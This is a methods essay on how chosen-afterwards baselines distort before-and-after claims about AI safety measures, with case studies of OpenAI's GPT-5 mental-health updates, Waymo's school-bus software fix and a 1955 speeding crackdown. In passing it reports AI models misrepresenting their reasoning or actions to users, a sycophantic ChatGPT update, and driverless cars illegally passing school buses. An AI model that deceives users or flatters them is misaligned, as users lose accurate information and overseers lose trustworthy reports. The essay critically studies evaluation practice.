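# Before-and-after evaluation of deployed AI safety measures when the baseline is chosen afterwards

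## What a before-and-after safety claim asserts

Companies keep changing their public AI systems after release. They retrain the model, add a monitor (a second program that watches conversations and can block or redirect a reply) or fix the surrounding software. When a change is meant to improve safety, they often publish the percentage by which harmful behaviour fell. A before-and-after evaluation is the comparison behind that percentage. The evaluator has to choose which weeks, model version or test result will represent "before", and often does so when the new results are already available. A baseline that the evaluator picks or constructs at that stage is a post-hoc baseline. It may be sensible, but the evaluator had the chance to see which choice made the safety measure look good.

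OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a claim of this form. It estimates that after an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, responses fell short of the company's desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often in conversations that touched on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on AI.

The intervention is the safety measure being evaluated, here the update. The outcome measure is the rate or score that the developer reports as improved, and it has a numerator, a denominator and a grading method. OpenAI's numerator counts responses that do not fully comply with its "taxonomies", which are written guides to good and bad model behaviour in sensitive conversations. For the mental-health figure, the denominator is the number of responses in challenging mental-health conversations, and responses are graded against the taxonomies.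 The baseline is the period, model version or test result that stands for "before". OpenAI identifies its baseline in a footnote as the version of GPT-5 that it released on 15 August 2025.

The same update can correctly be described with different percentages, depending on the baseline and outcome measure. For mental-health conversations in real use, OpenAI reports a 65% fall against the August version. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on challenging conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses. An automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations scored the new model at 92% compliant and its predecessor at 27%, so failures fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%.

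None of them yet amounts to an effect. For that an evaluator needs the counterfactual, which is what the outcome would have been over the same period without the intervention:

effect = observed later rate − counterfactual rate

A negative effect means less harm. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for people who evaluate development programmes, writes the same thing as α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0). Here Y is the outcome and P the programme, and both terms refer to the same people at the same moment, once with the programme and once without it. Nobody can observe the second term. The users who had the new model in October did not also spend October with the old one, so an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened to them. The cheapest estimate is the rate from before:

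naive estimate = observed later rate − earlier rate

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the error:

naive estimate − effect = counterfactual rate − earlier rate

The naive before-and-after estimate is wrong by however much the rate would have changed without the safety measure, so it is correct only if the rate would have stayed the same.

A before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate an effect. The World Bank handbook classes it as a "counterfeit" estimate of the counterfactual. In the handbook's example, farmers receive small loans for fertiliser, and their rice harvest rises from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms per hectare. If there was a drought in the year of the loans, the harvest would have fallen without them, so the loans added more than 100 kilograms per hectare. If growing conditions improved that year, the loans added less.

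### An invented series

Suppose a developer counts harmful responses per 10,000 each month for a year and introduces a safety measure at the start of July.

| Period | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June (before) | 60 | 57 | 54 | 51 | 48 | 45 | 52.5 |
| July to December (after) | 40 | 37 | 34 | 31 | 28 | 25 | 32.5 |

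The naive reading compares the mean rate of harmful responses before and after the measure. The rate fell from 52.5 to 32.5 per 10,000, and the developer announces that the measure cut harmful responses by 38%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the rate was already falling before the measure was introduced in July. It fell by 3 a month from January, so by June it was a quarter below its January level, and it kept falling by 3 a month from July to December. Using 52.5 as the counterfactual assumes that, without the measure, the rate would have stopped falling in July and jumped back to its pre-July average. Few people would defend that assumption if they had to state it. Estimating how much of the drop of 20 the existing decline accounts for requires projecting that decline forward, as an interrupted time series analysis does.

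With the same twelve numbers, the estimated effect changes with the counterfactual. If the rate would have averaged 40 in the second half of the year without the measure, the effect is −7.5, a reduction of 19%. If a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) was spreading that summer and would have pushed the average to 60, the effect is −27.5, a reduction of 46%, and the developer's claim understates it. The effect can also change sign. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, present a hypothetical deployment in which outcomes were already improving before launch. The average after launch is better than the average before it, but worse than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued, so the system made outcomes worse even though the simple comparison showed a gain.

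### Rival explanations for the same fall

A fall like the one from 52.5 to 32.5 has several possible causes besides the measure:

- There may be a pre-existing trend, as in the table, which began before the intervention, has other causes and would have continued.
- Regression to the mean produces a fall whenever a developer acts because of an unusually bad month, since the month after an extreme one tends to be less extreme whatever anybody does.
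- The instrument may have changed: a new grader, a rewritten rubric or a different threshold on a classifier can lower the count while the model behaves as it always did.
- The developer may have shipped other changes at the same time, and one of those did the work.
- The mix of users or tasks may have shifted towards conversations that seldom go wrong.

Developers of commercial chatbots rarely ship one change alone. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained a model, expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Rerouting could lower a rate measured across the whole service even if no single model had improved. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall in the mental-health category to the update to GPT-5, but for suicide and self-harm it reports a 65% fall as it rolled out "additional safeguards and the improved model",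 which is a claim about the combined changes.

A newer OpenAI announcement, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), has the same structure. It describes new training together with "safety summaries", short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to a later one. On internal tests that spread warning signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. If the old and new systems faced the same test conversations, a change in who uses ChatGPT cannot explain those gains. The announcement gives no separate figures for the training and the summaries, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

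Someone who wants to know whether the new release is safer than the old one can treat the whole package as the intervention. But someone at another company who is deciding whether to build safety summaries needs to know the effect of that component, which the combined percentage doesn't show. An evaluator also can't always find the effect of a package by testing its parts separately and adding up the results. OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial individually, but may have contributed to the problem when combined.

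The mix of users and tasks can change just as easily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience in spring 2025 at 500 million people a week. School terms, price changes and launches in new countries can all alter what those people type in. Suppose, for illustration, that personal-advice conversations produce 100 harmful responses per 10,000 and coding conversations produce 5. If each makes up half the traffic, the overall rate is 52.5. If the share of personal advice then falls to 29%, the overall rate falls to just over 32.5. This reproduces the whole 38% drop with no change in how the model behaves in either type of conversation. Such a shift may well coincide with the safety measure, because the same release may also improve coding and so attract more coders. Wilder and Zhou ask anyone who reports a before-and-after comparison of a deployed system to publish at least the trend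 before launch and the change in the make-up of the population.

### The Connecticut crackdown on speeding

The practice of checking a before-and-after figure against a list of rival explanations developed in the social research of the 1960s. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, a 1968 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross, applied it to a road-safety campaign. The paper reports that 324 people died on Connecticut's roads in 1955, a record for the decade. On 23 December that year, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that convicted speeders would lose their licences for thirty days for a first offence, sixty for a second and indefinitely for a third. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956. Ribicoff claimed that the programme had saved forty lives, a 12.3% reduction in deaths, and called it "definitely worthwhile".

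Officials changed the basis of the claim twice during the year. At the end of June the state had 22 fewer deaths than in the first half of 1955, a fall of 15%. After a bad late summer, the count at the beginning of September was 194, against 195 a year earlier. Officials then defended the crackdown on other grounds: deaths had risen 7% nationally, Connecticut's drivers had covered an extra 100 million vehicle miles without more deaths, and total accidents had gone up, so a smaller proportion of them were fatal. By the end of December the comparison with 1955 was favorable again, and Ribicoff went back to it. Comparing the state with the national trend is reasonable in itself, and he had already mentioned that trend in June. But officials relied on these other standards once the original one no longer supported their claim, which is how a post-hoc baseline usually comes about.

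Campbell and Ross then plotted deaths for every year from 1951 to 1959, and the drop of forty looked ordinary next to the other years' changes. It was the largest fall in the series, but only trivially larger than those of 1952, 1954 and 1958. It was also less than half the size of the rise from 1954 to 1955, which was the biggest change on the chart and came just before the crackdown. An exceptionally bad year probably caused the crackdown, and the year after an exceptionally bad one tends to be better anyway. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) turned this point into mock advice that administrators who need a success, earned or not, should pick the very worst year and the very worst place.

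The same problem is worse in monthly figures. Glass, in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, found that deaths per mile driven reached a five-year high in December 1955 and dropped steeply in January. They also dropped from December to January in six of the eight winters in the data, and the drop two years later was almost as large. If an evaluator had compared the last month before the crackdown with the first month after it, much of the difference would have been seasonal.

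The other rival explanations were weaker. Campbell and Ross considered a dry year and safer 1956 cars and found neither very plausible. They also looked for a change in record keeping, which is a serious possibility with official statistics. Recorded suicides in Prussia, for example, rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over recording them from the local police. They found no such change in Connecticut. The remaining explanation was chance, whose plausibility depends on the size of the population. The same 12.3% drop in a single township would have left them "totally unimpressed". As Campbell points out, significance tests address chance but none of the other explanations. A fall caused by regression to the mean can easily be statistically significant.

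Evidence from after 1956 and from outside the state supported part of Ribicoff's claim. Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Death rates fell in all five states in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell further than Connecticut's without a comparable crackdown, which on its own would count heavily against the claim. But over the next three years Rhode Island's rate climbed while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the four neighbours combined widened each year. Regression to the mean, which can explain one drop from an unusually high year, does not plausibly explain a gap that was still growing three years later.

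They concluded in 1968 that deaths had shown a sustained downward trend, but that there was "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was responsible. A year later Campbell went a little further and concluded that the crackdown had some effect beyond regression to the mean. That is a much weaker claim than Ribicoff's claim of forty lives saved in a year, and it rests mostly on data that did not exist when Ribicoff spoke.

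Campbell insists that a rival explanation invalidates a result only if it is plausible in the particular case, so the list of rivals is not a reason to dismiss every before-and-after figure. The next step is to look for records that bear on the explanation. To check whether a dry year or seat belts could explain a result, he suggests weather records and belt sales. For the invented 38%, a critic would need to name what else the developer shipped in July, or which users arrived or left, and say which way that would push the rate. The release notes and the monthly breakdown of traffic by task would resolve much of this, but usually only the developer has both.

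## Fixing the start date and the baseline window

An evaluator who has the release notes and the monthly figures still has to decide which months count as "before". In the invented series, the developer's 38% fall came from comparing January through June with July through December. With only January and February as the baseline, the earlier mean is 58.5 and the fall is 44%. With June alone, the earlier rate is 45 and the fall is 28%. A press officer could defend any of these baselines, because a half-year average smooths out noise, the start of the year is a natural reference point, and the latest month is closest to the launch.

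The follow-up period matters as much as the baseline. Comparing June with July gives a fall of 11%, while comparing January with December gives a fall of 58%. If an evaluator may use any unbroken run of months on each side of the launch, there are 21 possible baselines and 21 possible follow-up periods, which makes 441 arithmetically correct comparisons from the same twelve monthly figures.

### What it costs to search for a baseline

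In that series, the early months make the measure look more effective than it was because the rate was falling, a trend visible on a chart. But searching for a good baseline produces an apparent gain even when the rate has no trend. Suppose the true rate stays at 50 per 10,000, and each month's figure varies around it independently, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of 4. An evaluator looks at ten earlier months and picks the highest as "before". The highest of ten such figures is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so the chosen month will average 1.54 × 4 = 6.2 above it, or 56.2. The later months average 50, so the evaluator reports a fall of about 11% even though the measure had no effect.

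Much of that bias comes early in the search. The best of three draws averages 0.85, more than half the figure for ten, and the best of twenty averages only 1.87. An evaluator can therefore introduce much of the bias without being dishonest or very persistent, just by trying three date ranges on a dashboard and keeping the one with the clearest picture. A significance test won't detect the problem unless it accounts for the search. If the later rate is known precisely, a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate for a single baseline will raise a false alarm 40% of the time when applied to the best of ten.

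Real baselines usually overlap, and this makes the search less profitable. January to June and February to July share five months, so a chance spike in April raises both, and switching from one to the other gains little. If every pair of windows has the same correlation ρ, the average advantage of the best one is:

advantage of the best of ten = 1.54 × √(1 − ρ) standard deviations

At a correlation of 0.75, the highest of ten windows would sit 0.77 standard deviations above the true rate, half the figure for independent windows. The advantage of choosing among windows disappears only when the correlation reaches 1, which means that the windows are all the same. Averaging over several months also reduces the advantage. The mean of six months has a standard deviation of 4/√6 = 1.6 rather than 4, so the highest of ten six-month windows with a correlation of 0.75 would sit about 1.3 above the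 true rate and produce a false gain of about 2.5%. Letting the evaluator vary the length of the window as well removes some of this protection, because rates vary more over short windows, which therefore tend to give the highest baseline.

### Starting at a peak

The 11% false gain can also appear when nobody searches for a favorable baseline. Suppose a developer fixed a rule years ago to compare results after each safety measure with those from the month before its launch. If the developer launches measures only after unusually bad months, and this launch follows the worst of ten, the baseline is again the largest of ten draws and the false gain is the same. This is regression to the mean, as in Connecticut after 1955. Writing the rule down in advance doesn't prevent it, because the bad month prompts the launch and so becomes the baseline.

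A longer baseline dilutes the peak, and leaving out the month that prompted the launch removes it. Either can be a mistake if the peak had a cause that would have persisted. When a faulty software release doubles the rate of harm, the rate won't fall by itself, and an evaluator who excludes the bad weeks as a fluke will understate how much the repair reduced harm. The evaluator has to find out why the rate rose before deciding whether to include those weeks in the baseline.

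### Waymo's school-bus fix in Austin

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, faced both problems in the autumn of 2025. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its flashing red lights or its stop arm, and Waymo's cars in Austin kept driving past. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, cameras on the Austin Independent School District's buses recorded 19 illegal passes between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers put the average at 1.5 a week. They complained that five of the 19 had come after a 5 November letter in which Waymo gave assurances that software updates were in place.

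Waymo gives a later date for the fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes a gradual rollout that began on 5 November and reached the whole fleet by 17 November, so both dates have a basis. All five of the passes in the district's complaint happened between those dates, when some cars had the new software and others did not. This was hard to see from outside at the time. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, was still asking Waymo whether it had made an appropriate fix.

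By mid-January the district's count had reached 24. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported a 20th citation as of 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) dated the next four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. 13 December was a Saturday, so that date may be wrong, but a day or two either way makes no difference here. The table gives weekly rates up to 14 January for each candidate start date. The last column excludes three weeks of holiday, assuming the schools closed for one week at Thanksgiving and two around New Year.

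| Start date | Passes before | Passes after | Weekly rate before | Weekly rate after | Change | Change per school week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November, counting only to 14 November | 14 in 79 days | 5 in 9 days | 1.24 | 3.89 | +213% | +213% |
| 5 November | 14 in 79 days | 10 in 70 days | 1.24 | 1.00 | −19% | +15% |
| 17 November | 19 in 91 days | 5 in 58 days | 1.46 | 0.60 | −59% | −35% |
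| 5 to 17 November left out | 14 in 79 days | 5 in 58 days | 1.24 | 0.60 | −51% | −24% |
| 10 December, when Waymo filed the recall | 20 in 114 days | 4 in 35 days | 1.23 | 0.80 | −35% | +2% |

On the figures the district had in November, the rate of illegal passes tripled after Waymo said the updates were in place. Measured from Waymo's date, it fell by more than half. Both sides were discussing the same cars, and most of their disagreement comes from twelve days in November. The recall date is the weakest choice of start date, although it was the most public. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported the district's complaint that violations had continued after the December recall. But a recall of this kind is a filing, and by 10 December every affected car had been running the new software for more than three weeks.

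The row that leaves out 5 to 17 November is the best of the five for estimating the effect of the completed fix, because it separates cars with the old software from cars with the new software as well as dates alone can. Its 51% figure still needs several corrections.

School holidays make the most difference, because cars can't pass a school bus that isn't running and almost all of the holiday falls after the fix. Allowing for the holiday cuts the reduction from 51% to 24%, and with 5 November as the start date it turns a fall into a rise. The count is also uncertain. Blad gives 23 where other outlets give 24, CBS News reported the date of the 20th citation rather than that of the pass, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, mentions a further incident on 14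 January that may not be among the 24. With four to six passes after 17 November, the rate per school week was between 0.76 and 1.14, below the 1.46 of the thirteen weeks up to the fix. With numbers this small, chance could account for the gap. If the rate per school week had not changed on 17 November, five or fewer of the 24 passes would have fallen after that date about one time in four.

Delays in counting also make the fix look more effective. The cameras send footage to a contractor, whose staff filter it before the district's police decide whether to issue a citation, so counts for the most recent weeks are the least complete. Between 18 and 20 November, the district's lawyers learned of three more passes from a period that had already ended, which raised its total from 16 to 19. A count in mid-January may also have missed passes from early January. To treat both periods alike, an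 evaluator would wait until the later footage had been under review for as long as the earlier footage, or count only passes that the district confirmed within a fixed time of the event, such as 30 days.

Fleet mileage could push the estimate the other way. If Waymo's cars drove 20% further each week in Austin after the fix than before it, 0.95 passes per school week would equal 0.79 at the old mileage, and the fall from 1.46 would be 46% instead of 35%. Public records don't give the Austin mileage. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation on 17 October, gives national figures of about two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 cars. The recall covered 3,067 cars, but the difference doesn't measure growth because the 2,000 figure is an estimate.

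Encounters with stopped buses would be a better basis than miles, and in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, NHTSA demanded the number of encounters for every car. For each incident, it also asked for the software version, the incident date and the report date. With the software version, an evaluator could sort the five disputed passes by whether the car already had the fix, which would largely settle the argument over 5 and 17 November. The encounter counts would help less, because NHTSA asked only for a total per car, not a split by date.

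### What the fix was meant to repair

To test whether the fix cured the defect, a baseline that starts in mid-September is better than one that starts on the first day of school. In its recall report, Waymo traces the defect to a software release of 20 August, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. Cars with that release would stop for a school bus, determine that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Engineers found the fault in October while looking into increased rates of passes, so the fix was a measure launched because of a peak. But this peak had an identified cause, and the company had no reason to expect the rate to fall without a software change.

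But the defect doesn't explain all of Austin's passes. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 had some other cause. Even a perfect fix for the defect could have left those passes untouched. The 12 January incident seems to be of that kind. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

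This only partly excuses Waymo. The company attributed 12 citations to the defect over seven weeks, then none between 14 November and the filing on 10 December, but it chose which citations to attribute afterwards. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo also believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Every illegal pass counts against that broader claim, whatever the cause.

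### The case since January

In November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, said that NHTSA had opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall was adequate. The regulator said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo's completion date for the software fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing, points out that the total number of incidents is confidential and stresses that opening a query isn't a finding that the fix failed.

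Most of the incidents reportedly came after the fix, but how damning that is depends on the two windows, which NHTSA hasn't published. If it counted from the start of the school year to the opening of the query on 6 November 2026, there were 13 weeks before the fix and more than 50 after it. The weekly rate could then have fallen by almost three quarters, and most incidents would still have come after the fix. If the incidents instead stopped at the beginning of March, as Waymo's statement about citations might suggest, the later ones happened within about 15 weeks, three of them school holidays. A majority would then mean that the rate per school week rose after the fix.

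Waymo's "since March" has a similar weakness. A company that picks its start date after looking at the citations can always begin just after the last one and report zero. Still, this gap is too long to be luck. There were about 20 school weeks from the start of April to early November, assuming a twelve-week summer holiday. At the winter rate of 0.95 citations a week, Austin alone would have produced about 19. If Waymo's statement is accurate, and the cars still drive at school-run hours, something clearly improved. The November fix can't explain the improvement, because citations continued for months after every car had it. A later change by Waymo is a more likely cause, but the company hasn't said publicly what it changed or when.

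### Writing the window down in advance

Much of this dispute was avoidable. To preregister an evaluation is to write down how it will be done before the results exist, and to leave a dated copy with someone who can show that nobody has altered it since. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out the fix ahead of the normal release schedule. A one-page plan from that day could have read:

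- The baseline runs from the day the August release reached most of the fleet to the day before the first car gets the fix.
- The days between the first car and the last are in neither period.
- The follow-up covers the next twelve school weeks, whatever happens in them.
- Days without school buses or without Waymo service don't count.
- A pass counts if the district confirms it within 30 days.
- The main result is the number of passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus.

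A company can estimate beforehand how long the follow-up needs to be. At the earlier rate, Austin would have about 17 passes in twelve school weeks, so a halving would be barely distinguishable from chance. To detect a smaller reduction, the company would have to wait longer or include more cities.

A plan protects against searching for a favourable comparison only if its author hasn't yet seen the data. This is difficult for developers, whose staff watch dashboards all day. They have nearly always seen the baseline numbers by launch day, so a plan written then fixes the follow-up period but can still contain a flattering baseline. A standing rule for all launches, such as using the six months up to the first deployment, avoids this problem because nobody can tune it to one particular measure. Evaluators may still depart from a plan, provided they report the planned result next to the new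 one and give the reason.

### When the results are already in

An evaluator who comes to the data late can't preregister anything but can use a specification curve to show how much the choice of window matters. The evaluator runs every defensible version of the analysis, sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and plots them with a key to the choices behind each one. For the invented series, with the follow-up fixed at July to December, the estimated fall ranges from 28% to 46% across the 21 possible baselines, with a median of 38%.

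The developer's announced figure of 38% is exactly the median, but it becomes the most favourable result if the evaluator reasonably requires the baseline to run right up to the launch. Only six windows then qualify, from June alone to the full half-year, and they give 28%, 30%, 32%, 34%, 36% and 38%. The evaluation therefore also needs a rule for which windows count as defensible, preferably written by somebody who hasn't seen the estimates. Without one, a developer can fill the curve with twenty near-copies of its favourite window. The share of windows that agree isn't a probability, because the windows mostly reuse the same months.

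A specification curve also cannot reveal an error that all its versions share. All 21 baselines ignore the earlier decline, so they are all wrong in the same direction. Placebo dates can expose such an error. The evaluator picks a date on which nothing was introduced, pretends that the measure began then, and applies the same method. In the invented series, with a placebo date at the start of April, the mean rate falls from 57 in January to March to 48 in April to June, so the method finds a 16% fall even though there was no measure. At the real launch date, again with three months on each side, the rate falls from 48 to 37, or 23%, so most of the apparent effect also appears without a launch.

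With a longer history, an evaluator can test many placebo dates and count how many show a fall as large as the real one. If 12 out of 100 do, the real result isn't very unusual. Twenty placebo dates can't support a strong claim even if the real date shows the largest fall, because that would happen by chance about 5% of the time, and overlapping windows make the effective number of dates smaller still. Every placebo window should end before the real launch, or a measure that works will affect the placebo results. The 35% fall at the recall date in the Austin table can't serve as a placebo result, because some of the weeks before 10 December already had the fix.

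The placebo dates should also resemble the real one. If the developer acted after a very bad month, the fair comparison is with other very bad months after which nobody acted. If the launch was in January, other Januaries are the natural placebos. Glass in effect ran such a test by comparing Connecticut's winters.

### When a late choice is the better one

A strict rule against choosing the window late would sometimes produce a worse estimate, because people learn things after a launch that bear on the baseline. Suppose the developer in the invented series discovers in August that its logging system was down for half of March, so that the recorded rate for that month was 27 when it should have been 54. Excluding March raises the baseline mean from 48 to 52.2 and the estimated fall from 32% to 38%, which is almost exactly what the complete data would have given. The exclusion is therefore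 correct, even though it was made late and makes the measure look better.

Waymo's case is similar. An evaluator writing a plan in July 2025 would not have known about the August release, and a fixed start date of 5 November would have put weeks when the fleet was only partly updated into the follow-up. The better baseline, from mid-September to 5 November, depends on facts that Waymo published only in December. An evaluator who refused to use them would have avoided the suspicion of cherry-picking but answered a less useful question.

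The reason for excluding a month should not come from its result, as it does when someone drops March because it "looks odd". An outage is a better reason because the engineers' incident log records it whether the harmful-response rate that month was high or low. To let others check this, a developer can have someone decide on exclusions from the logs alone, without seeing the rates, and apply the same rule after the launch. If March is excluded from the baseline because half a month of logs is missing, October must be excluded from the follow-up for the same reason, even when its low rate helps the developer's claim. The developer should then publish both numbers, 32% and 38%, with the dates of the outage, so that a reader who doubts the reason can see how much the exclusion changes the result.

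## Avoiding test cases picked for the old system's failures

Choosing test cases can inflate a result in the same way as choosing months. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful reply once and a harmless one the next time. When a developer collects the tasks in which the model misbehaved during a bad spell, some of those failures are due to chance. The old model would also have done better on a second attempt, so even if most of the tasks go well after a fix is installed, that alone doesn't show that the fix worked.

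Suppose a model misbehaves at random in 5% of runs, whatever the task, and a developer gives it 1,000 tasks:

1. About 50 tasks end in failure, and the developer keeps those 50 as a test set.
2. The developer changes nothing and runs the 50 again.
3. Each task has the same 5% chance of failing as before, so about 2.5 of them fail.

Failures have fallen by 95%, from 50 to 2.5, even though the model is the same. This is regression to the mean, as in the Connecticut example, but the baseline here is a set of tasks on which the model was unlucky rather than an unlucky year on the roads.

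The false fall is smaller when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that 100 of the tasks trip the model 40% of the time and the other 900 only 1% of the time. The first run produces 40 failures on the hard tasks and 9 on the easy ones, or 49 in all. When the developer reruns those 49, the hard tasks produce 16 failures and the easy ones almost none, so the apparent fall is 67%. If p is a task's probability of failure, the general formula is:

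false fall = 1 − (mean of p² ÷ mean of p)

If every task either always fails or never does, the two means are equal and the false fall is zero. The more the failures depend on luck, the closer the false fall gets to 100%.

This makes a real improvement hard to see. If a fix halves every task's failure probability, the rerun in the first example gives 1.25 failures instead of 2.5, so the developer would report a fall of 97.5%, compared with 95% for a fix that does nothing. A significance test doesn't help. McNemar's test, a common choice for comparing two systems on the same cases, counts only the cases whose result changed. Every case in the set started as a failure, so its result can only change for the better. In the mixed example, 33 cases improve and none gets worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, that would happen about once in nine billion tries.

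### When failures move elsewhere

Such a test is unfair even without the randomness. Retraining changes which prompts a model handles badly, and a test built from the old model's failures leaves out the prompts that only the new model fails on. Suppose the old model always fails on 500 of 10,000 prompts and the new one always fails on a different 500. They are equally safe, but on the old model's 500 failures the new model scores 100% and the old one scores zero. A test built from the new model's failures would give the opposite result.

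OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often the Thinking versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which reason before they answer, misrepresented their reasoning or actions to the user. On prompts resembling traffic that had led to deception before, the rate fell from 11.8% for GPT-5.1 to 5.4% for GPT-5.2. On questions that required a strict answer format and referred to images the testers had removed, it rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts demanded, for example, only an integer, and the model obeyed instead of pointing out that there was no image. A developer who had tested only on earlier failures would have missed the increase.

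The same results also show that selected cases can understate an improvement. In conversations with real users, the deception rate fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, a reduction of 79%, compared with 54% on the selected prompts. One possible reason is that prompts a model has failed on before include many hard cases that a retrained model also gets wrong.

### The October 2025 tests

OpenAI tested its October 2025 update to ChatGPT on selected cases and also used other baselines. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one of the documents in which OpenAI publishes safety results for its models, introduced a test set for mental health and another for emotional reliance. OpenAI built both around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The sets didn't exist when the August model came out, so OpenAI later ran that model on them to get the "before" figures. The share of compliant replies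 rose from 27% to 92% on the mental-health set and from 50% to 97% on the emotional-reliance set.

The table turns the scores into reductions in failing replies and sets them beside the estimates from production traffic and from clinicians.

| Category | Hard test, against the August model | Production traffic, against the August model | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 89% (73% to 8%) | 65% | 39% |
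| Emotional reliance | 94% (50% to 3%) | about 80% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% (23% to 9%) | 65% | 52% |

For the two new categories, the hard tests show by far the largest improvement. Regression to the mean probably explains little of the difference, because OpenAI scored the August model by running it again on the finished test, not by counting its original bad replies. A conversation it had failed through bad luck could therefore go well the second time. The model still failed on 73% of the mental-health conversations, and on 75% when OpenAI ran it again for a later system card.

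Selecting test cases this way can exaggerate the new model's improvement even without luck, because the test may target the August model's weaknesses and miss different ones in the October model. Two older self-harm test sets give some idea of how much difference this makes. They were available when the August model came out, so OpenAI can't have filled them with that model's failures unless it revised them later. Failing replies fell by 47% and 44% on those sets. Scores also rose in most of the harm categories that the update did not target, but by far less than in the two new categories. The self-harm comparison is flawed too, because OpenAI had worked on self-harm for longer and may have left less to improve.

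The hard tests give good evidence that the October model handles a known kind of failure much better than the August model did, because both were tested on the same conversations. They don't show how much less often users get a bad reply. The production estimate comes closer to measuring that, and OpenAI sensibly used it for the headline claim of 65% to 80%. Its weakness is that the users and their conversations may have changed between the two periods. It would also overstate the earlier rate if OpenAI picked the "challenging" conversations it counted partly because the August model had replied badly, rather than only by what users wrote.

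The clinicians' comparison can't isolate the October update, because the 39% to 52% gain covers everything that changed between GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5, including the launch of GPT-5 itself. The 39% is therefore neither a better nor a worse estimate of the update's effect than the 65%. The gain is smaller despite covering a longer span of development, perhaps because GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August model did, or because the clinicians had different cases and stricter standards. Clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, and random disagreement tends to shrink a measured difference.

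### The two categories in later system cards

OpenAI kept testing for both problems, so we can compare a baseline chosen afterwards with later results, which is rarely possible. The table shows the share of the Instant models' replies that were safe.

| System card | Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5, August version | 27.3% | 50.7% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5, October version | 92.6% | 97.6% |
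| November 2025 | GPT-5, August version | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5, October version | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 93.8% |

The November figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The August model's score for emotional reliance rose by 18 percentage points in two weeks, although OpenAI lists it as the same model. With more than 1,000 conversations in the test, chance would move the score by only two or three points. OpenAI doesn't explain the rise. A second run would produce a rise like this if OpenAI had picked the conversations because the August model replied badly to them in the October run. A revised test or grader is more likely, because the August model's score in an older category, personal data, also rose between the same two cards, from 87.6% to 96.6%.

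The choice of baseline affects the gain in points much more than the percentage drop in failing replies. The update raised the emotional-reliance score by 47 points from the October baseline and by 30 points from the November baseline, but failing replies fell by about 95% in both comparisons.

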